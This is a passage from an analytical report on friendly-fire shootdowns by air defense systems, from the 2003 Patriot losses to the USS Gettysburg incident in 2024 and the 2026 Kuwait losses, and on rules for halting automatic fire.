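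Two days after the Tornado's loss, an F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. That outcome was lucky and does not show that waiting is safe. But such a missile homes in on the radar, which has no crew inside, whereas an interceptor that hits a jet will usually kill people. With no Iraqi aircraft known to be flying, stopping this one battery from firing in self-defense seems a reasonable tradeoff. The case would be much weaker against an enemy whose air force was flying.

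A halt triggered by a limit on false tracks would depend on counting them, and the count was incomplete and scattered. In Echo's battalion, which had been writing daily reports since before the war, any sensible limit would have been passed long before 2 April. But with hundreds of false tracks reported, the halt might never have been lifted, and a halt that applies to every launch differs little from semi-automatic mode.

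For the Tornado, whether the rule triggered would have depended on how commanders wrote it. The false tracks mostly looked like ballistic missiles, so a separate count for anti-radiation missiles might have been zero. Even if the rule had triggered, it may not have prevented the launch, because the crew reportedly did make a kind of second check, repeating the IFF query and asking other units on the radio, and still fired. An order to look again achieves little unless it specifies what the crew has to find before it may fire.

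### The standby measure as a trial

The standby measure introduced after the Tornado's loss was close to a halt condition. It failed on 2 April because a single order lifted it and nobody was required to examine the track first.

A better halt condition would have separated the order to prepare from the order to fire. For instance, it could have blocked automatic fire until a second person had read out the track's speed and given a different command. This would have been a small change in procedure, but there is no public information on whether Patriot's switches and software would have allowed it for ballistic missiles. A procedure alone might also have failed, because the soldiers reportedly skipped a check they were already supposed to make.

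The standby measure may also provide some evidence about whether a human step before launch leaves enough time to intercept a real missile. On 27 March, five days after the Tornado was lost, a battery hit a missile that was already close to its target. Batteries were probably using standby by then, but the published accounts do not give the status of that battery's launchers. If they were on standby, someone made them ready in time, which would show that the human step was workable at least once.

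### Removing the authority to fire

After White's death, the Air Force went much further. According to Hawley, it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This was also a kind of halt, which applied to every target and which only someone outside the battalion could lift.

A halt condition would very probably have saved both aircraft. The controlling authority could draw on a wider picture of the airspace, and an E-3 was tracking White's F/A-18 as friendly. The battery that shot down the Tornado would have had to relay its request through a neighboring unit's radio and might not have received an answer within a minute, but under this rule it could not have launched without one.

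The same delay would have applied to a real missile. Hawley writes that ballistic missile timelines are often too short for such approval to be practical, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Patriot did not fire again in the war. Luckily, Hawley adds, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the rule was never tested in the situation where it was most likely to fail.

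All nine engagements of real missiles therefore took place in about the first two weeks. If Iraq had kept firing at that rate for the rest of the 30 days that the Defense Science Board counts, there would have been about ten more. The number was likely to be lower because coalition troops were overrunning the country, and in fact there were no more, but the Air Force could not have known that in advance. Its restriction outlasted the war, and Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for any Patriot shot.

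One order from inside the battalion could lift the standby measure without any new evidence. The restriction brought in new evidence by requiring the Air Force's approval, but that approval might have arrived after an incoming missile did. A workable halt condition would have needed a check that the battery or its command center could complete alone in a few seconds. Checking flight path and speed would have met that need better than any check that depended on the data links of 2003.

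### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, includes a general form of halt condition. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including those that an operator can override. The directive does not name Patriot, but the system's automatic mode seems to fit that definition.

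The directive requires testing and training to give enough confidence that such a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If the weapon cannot do this, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

The directive's halt clause would not necessarily have stopped either launch. It applies when the weapon cannot stay within its limits, and a computer has to detect that first. Patriot's computer had classified each target as something it was allowed to engage, in an area it was defending, and the public record contains no sign that the system exceeded any programmed limit. The directive does not specify how uncertain a classification must be before a weapon has to stop.

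The clause might apply more directly to the interceptor that hit White if Hawley is right that its seeker found the jet instead of a ballistic missile. An interceptor that cannot find the kind of object it was sent to destroy arguably cannot complete the engagement as intended. It is unknown whether the seeker could have told a jet from a missile in the last moments of flight.

Other parts of the directive match the failures of 2003 more closely. Displays must clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and "ready" did not meet that standard. The military must also monitor whether changes in a weapon's operating environment call for more testing. Comparing false tracks with confirmed launches would have been one way to do this in Kuwait.

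The Department of Defense also recognizes that halting can interfere with the mission. Its definition of failure includes human error, broken communications and unanticipated situations, but the department says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets".

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts from this review supervised systems that defend occupied installations against sudden or saturation attacks, a description that would fit a Patriot battery guarding a base. Exempt systems must still meet the requirement to stop or ask an operator.

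The directive's text does not mention the 2003 shootdowns. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012. Paul Scharre, who had a leading role in Pentagon policy on autonomous systems between 2008 and 2013, later cited both shootdowns in his preface to Hawley's 2017 report and called the lessons from Patriot "vital". This makes some influence plausible but does not show that the shootdowns led to the halt clause.

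A broader demand for human control predated the directive and had not been enough to prevent the launches. Hawley writes that systems such as Patriot had operated for roughly 20 years under a similar legal mandate. The law he cites bars certain strategic missile defenses from firing "except by affirmative human decision". On 2 April 2003 someone did make a decision before the launch, but apparently did not know that it was the last human decision before the system fired.

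According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. The update was still pending in late July, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions without rewriting the whole policy. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and a new version could change the wording of the halt clause.

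## Changes after 2003 and later shootdowns of friendly aircraft

Years before Directive 3000.09 existed, British and American officials were working on specific faults from 2003. The table lists the main repairs, though it is easier to find out who asked for each one than whether anyone finished it.

| Fault in 2003 | Repair | Who asked for it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some IFF failures gave no cockpit warning | A warning for every failure | Head of RAF Strike Command | Under way in May 2004; completion unconfirmed |
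| Nobody confirmed in flight that the Tornado's transponder replied | A query and reply after each take-off | Head of RAF Strike Command | Under way in May 2004; completion unconfirmed |
| Return routes ignored the Patriot batteries | Closer coordination between airspace planners and operations staff | RAF Board | Under way in May 2004; completion unconfirmed |
| Mode 4 often failed | A lasting fix | Defense Science Board | Forces have moved to Mode 5 |
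| Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles | Better classification software | Not public | The Army announced improvements in December 2004; few details are public |
| Crews had little control over an automatic engagement | More operator control, with new software, displays and training | Defense Science Board | Extent of the changes unclear |
| A battery could fire on its own judgment | Air Force approval for each shot | Air Force | In force from April 2003, and still in 2017 |
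| Simulators could not show false tracks | Practice with "tough cases" | Hawley | Unclear; a test in 2012–13 still found training inadequate |

### The British repairs

The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command reviewed the RAF Board's report, accepted its 12 recommendations and added three of his own, including the two on IFF. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said the recommendations were "currently being implemented".

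The two IFF measures catch different failures. A cockpit warning works throughout the flight but detects only failures engineers know about, which is presumably why the Board first wanted more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. A query from the ground after take-off tests the whole exchange and can reveal faults nobody has thought of, but it happens only once.

ZG710's transponder may already have failed when the aircraft left Ali Al Salem. If so, the query would have exposed the fault before the aircraft reached Iraq. If the power supply failed over Baghdad, only the warning would have helped. In either case, the airmen could then have used the existing procedure for flying without IFF. The Board had called the instructions for that procedure misleading. None of the five recommendations that the Ministry of Defence published mentions rewriting them, though the other seven may.

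Most of the contributory factors the Board identified concerned Patriot, a US Army system whose problems Britain could not fix itself. The Board therefore recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did.

### Mode 5 and the new software

Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, should help where Mode 4 itself was unreliable. But it also needs a working transponder, so it probably would not save a Tornado that had the same power failure today.

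The Army's software announcement of December 2004 covered the right subjects, but the classification limits are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they now exclude a jet descending to land. They also do not know whether the screen now shows crews how uncertain a classification is. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which it thought would require changes to the displays and training as well as the software. Better classification alone would make the symbol on the screen wrong less often, but crews would still depend on it as much as before.

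Such a repair is hard to test because a live flight test normally involves one or two targets over a cleared range, whereas the trouble in Iraq came from a handful of errors among thousands of friendly flights. In its Patriot report for fiscal 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that could load the real equipment with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". They would also be useful for training and for verifying fixes. DOT&E asked the Army to field one or two more simulators as soon as possible, and to test Patriot in coalition exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons.

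That was good advice, but a simulator that adds friendly aircraft does not necessarily add false tracks. A crew could practice for weeks with simulated F/A-18s without ever seeing a symbol for a missile that wasn't there.

The 2005 report also describes a flight test that November in which a Patriot battery fired two PAC-3s at a target, then a third because it had received a false indication that a launch had failed. All three missed. The test did not involve friendly aircraft, but it shows that false information inside the system could still lead to an extra launch two years after the war.

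### Operational tests ten years on

By fiscal 2013, the Army had dealt satisfactorily with 14 of 21 open recommendations, according to DOT&E. The seven that remained included three that bear directly on the shootdowns:

- Test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. DOT&E had asked for this in almost the same words eight years earlier.
- Fly a test against a target that imitates an anti-radiation missile, to validate the models and simulations. Ten years after a crew took the Tornado for such a missile, DOT&E was still asking for this.
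- Improve training, which "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements".

DOT&E based its finding about training on a limited user test, a trial with ordinary soldiers, that ran from May 2012 to January 2013 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy, so the crews were less experienced than they should have been. The transfers do not excuse the result, because training had also been inadequate in the tests of the two previous software versions. The Army was evidently still moving experienced people elsewhere and leaving novices at the consoles, the practice Hawley had criticized.

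Patriot performed better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others. The details are classified, so these results do not show whether the system had become better at telling aircraft from missiles. DOT&E also complained that the Army had not examined its operating procedures thoroughly enough before the test, and that the procedures crews used against some threats had reduced the system's performance.

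The results of the same year's flight tests look much better: in five of them, Patriot intercepted four ballistic missile targets and three cruise missile targets. These results are evidence that Patriot can hit a missile, which the nine engagements in Iraq had already suggested, but they provide very little evidence about mistaken identity. DOT&E wanted future operational flight tests to include unannounced launches within long time windows, which implies that crews had a fairly good idea of when to expect a target and so did not need to ask whether the missile on their screen was real.

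In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests. He had studied Patriot's tests for decades and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, though he had long argued for better training. His statement is good evidence that the repairs had not removed the problem, but weaker evidence about whether it had become rarer. Judging that would require a count of the mistakes and of the friendly aircraft in each test.

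The Air Force's approval requirement is the change most likely to have prevented another such shootdown in combat, because it does not depend on Patriot classifying aircraft correctly. However, it does not address the cause of the 2003 shootdowns.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 interceptors at two Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet had been working as a tanker. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had identified it as an anti-ship cruise missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the ships. The jet's two airmen watched the interceptor turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths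 behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation, with some of the conclusions redacted, on 4 December 2025 (Abraham, 2026, *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft*). Even with the redactions, it is far more than the public has ever had on White's death, and it allows a fairly close comparison.

Unlike the Tornado case, where the IFF fault was on the aircraft, this one involved the ship's equipment. The Gettysburg's IFF was failing intermittently, in several ways. Sailors reported out-of-date IFF displays, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that the ship did not match to data from its shared radar network. A working system would have identified the jets correctly, TWZ reports, but the sailors on watch did not know that theirs was faulty.

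The Patriot battery in Kuwait had a similar weakness because it lacked its Mode 1 codes. In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire had reason to treat a missing reply as weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The sailors had even less chance to do so because they did not know about the fault.

A Navy officer later told reporters that the underlying IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. So the Navy had deployed a newer IFF mode with a software fault that it fully recognized only after it had shot down a jet. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. It is not yet known whether these changes work.

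The Gettysburg's shared air picture had gaps for several reasons, even though it was the strike group's air defense command ship and should have been one of the best-informed units in the area. Link 16, the data link that connects ships and aircraft, had been degraded for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The early warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

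The sailors believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, which made an approaching jet look hostile, much as the predicted impact point did on Echo's screen. Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The carrier's crew was presumably expecting both aircraft, so asking them how many were still in the air could have corrected the mistake without IFF or radar.

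The cruiser also had little practice with the ships it was defending. It had worked with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. The Navy's summary, reprinted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, lists this lack of joint training first among the causes, followed by a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people willing to challenge a bad decision, and poor cohesion in the group. Hawley might have written much the same about Patriot crews in 2003, although the Army had taught those crews to trust a machine, while the sailors mainly failed to correct one another.

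The investigation adds most to the record of 2003 on the subject of rules for stopping fire after a warning. At 11:25 p.m. by the Navy's clock, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The published account does not name the caller. Seck reports that the battle watch captain, who was running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ adds that calls for a ceasefire went ignored or unheard.

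The Navy had a codeword, "Bittersweet", which Seck describes as indicating possible friendly fire. It is only a warning, so someone still has to decide how to respond. A halt condition would have removed that decision, because the codeword would have stopped any further launches until the crew had accounted for the aircraft in the air.

It is less clear how much such a rule would have changed that night. The ship fired both interceptors within about a minute, so most of the five minutes came too late to affect the jets. A stop within the first few seconds might have prevented the second launch. It would not have saved the first jet unless the crew could have destroyed an interceptor already in flight, as a Patriot crew can with a hold-fire order. The long silence is also alarming because the ship had a third friendly jet among its targets, and something other than a prompt order from the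 battle watch captain kept the crew from firing at it.

A blanket ceasefire would also have been dangerous. A cruise missile flying 10 meters above the water at 270 meters per second would come over the horizon of a ship's radar 15 meters up at a distance of about 29 km, and would reach the ship less than two minutes later. The whole attack could happen during a five-minute ceasefire. A narrower rule would have weakened the ship's defenses much less. For example, it could have blocked fire only at new targets near the carrier's landing route until the carrier had confirmed that none of its jets was there.

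The Gettysburg shootdown differs from those of 2003 in several ways. One is that threats were much more frequent. The strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones during the attack, whereas Patriot engaged nine missiles in a month. A missile symbol on the Gettysburg was therefore better evidence of a missile than one on a Patriot screen, and ignoring it was more dangerous.

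Speed was also a poorer cue, because many cruise missiles fly at about a jet's speed, while a ballistic missile is normally much faster than a returning jet. In this respect the mistake resembles the loss of the Tornado more than that of White's F/A-18. The jet's flight path could still have helped, as the Tornado's could have, because the jet was coming in to land.

The captain of the Gettysburg decided to shoot, whereas in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown someone lifted a standby order without realizing that the system would then fire by itself. The investigators found the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and wrong on the information available at the time, and the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. By contrast, Central Command had found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent. The Gettysburg investigators also wrote that action at several levels could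 have prevented the shot. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait, March 2026

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six airmen ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation.

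The official account has hardly changed since. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in an update of 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and cites only Central Command's March statement. It does not identify the weapon, the shooter or the cause. In December, an Associated Press report, Toropin (2026), *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. That phrase can cover fighters as well as ground batteries, so it does little to identify what shot the jets down.

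The more specific account comes from unnamed sources. According to Rogoway (2026), writing for the defense website TWZ, The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 March that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets, citing three people familiar with initial reports. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar account from its own sources.

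In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated the Kuwaiti F/A-18's alleged role as fact, but a month later Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) still called the single-fighter account uncorroborated.

Some physical evidence suggests that a fighter shot the aircraft down. One F-15E spun to the ground with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. Rogoway thought this damage, and the survival of all six airmen, suggested small missiles fired from behind more than the heavy warhead of a ground-launched interceptor, though he did not rule out an interceptor. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video that appears to show the F/A-18 and an F-15E close together in the same frame, but nobody has publicly authenticated it.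 A fighter looks much more likely than a ground battery, but this judgment is based on press reports and pictures.

Early suspicion fell on Patriot, which Kuwait operates. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said on 5 March that the "general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, two days after the Journal had reported otherwise. It treated the loss as a warning about AI in weapons but offered no evidence that either Patriot or AI was involved, and Central Command's statement mentions neither. The 2003 shootdowns made Patriot an obvious suspect and are a reason to investigate it, but they are not evidence that it fired in this case.

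The comparison with 2003 therefore depends mostly on facts that are not yet known. No official has said whether the F-15Es were answering IFF queries or whether the shooter sent any. Three independent transponder failures are very unlikely, since at the invented failure rate of one in 20 they would coincide once in 8,000 times. As with White and his squadron commander, a shared cause is more plausible, such as wrong codes, a fault in the shooter's equipment, or a shooter who never sent a query.

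It is also unclear what air picture the shooter had. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* argues that the coalition's national systems worked side by side without sharing tracks in time, so that "Each partner saw its own picture." If that was true of Kuwait's forces that morning, their position was somewhat like that of the isolated battery in 2003. But the commentary is an opinion about the coalition's defenses in general, not a finding about this shootdown.

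It is fairly well established that Kuwaiti pilots and gunners had better grounds for expecting enemy jets than anyone in Kuwait had in 2003. Iraq's air force never flew against the 2003 invasion, whereas Central Command says Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking when the Kuwaitis shot at the Americans. In June, three men claiming to be Iranian pilots said on state television that they had bombed a US base in Kuwait in two F-5 fighters, and that their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting. The men hid their faces and had an obvious interest in making the claim.

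No published timeline gives the intervals between the three hits or shows whether anybody called for a ceasefire. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the first crew may have had no warning until one exploded. The airmen near the Gettysburg could see the interceptor coming and the ship that fired it, but the F-15E crews may have learned they were under attack only when the first jet was hit. A warning would then have had to reach a pilot of another air force in time to save the second and third jets.

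A close-range shot by a fighter pilot would bear almost no resemblance to the Patriot shootdowns. No computer would have had to misclassify a jet as a missile, and the pilot could have looked at the target. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that he could not understand how anyone had made the mistake, unless perhaps a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot, who then saw "what he wanted to see". This was only a guess, but such direction would resemble the command center's role on 2 April. Visual identification can also fail. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots misidentified two Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

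Another loss is too recent for comparison. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and Central Command, in a preliminary assessment, attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The term could cover a crew that targets a friendly jet by mistake, as the Gettysburg's did, and perhaps also a missile that veers from its intended target and hits a friendly aircraft, as Hawley believes happened to White. These faults require different fixes, and Central Command has not said whether either occurred here.
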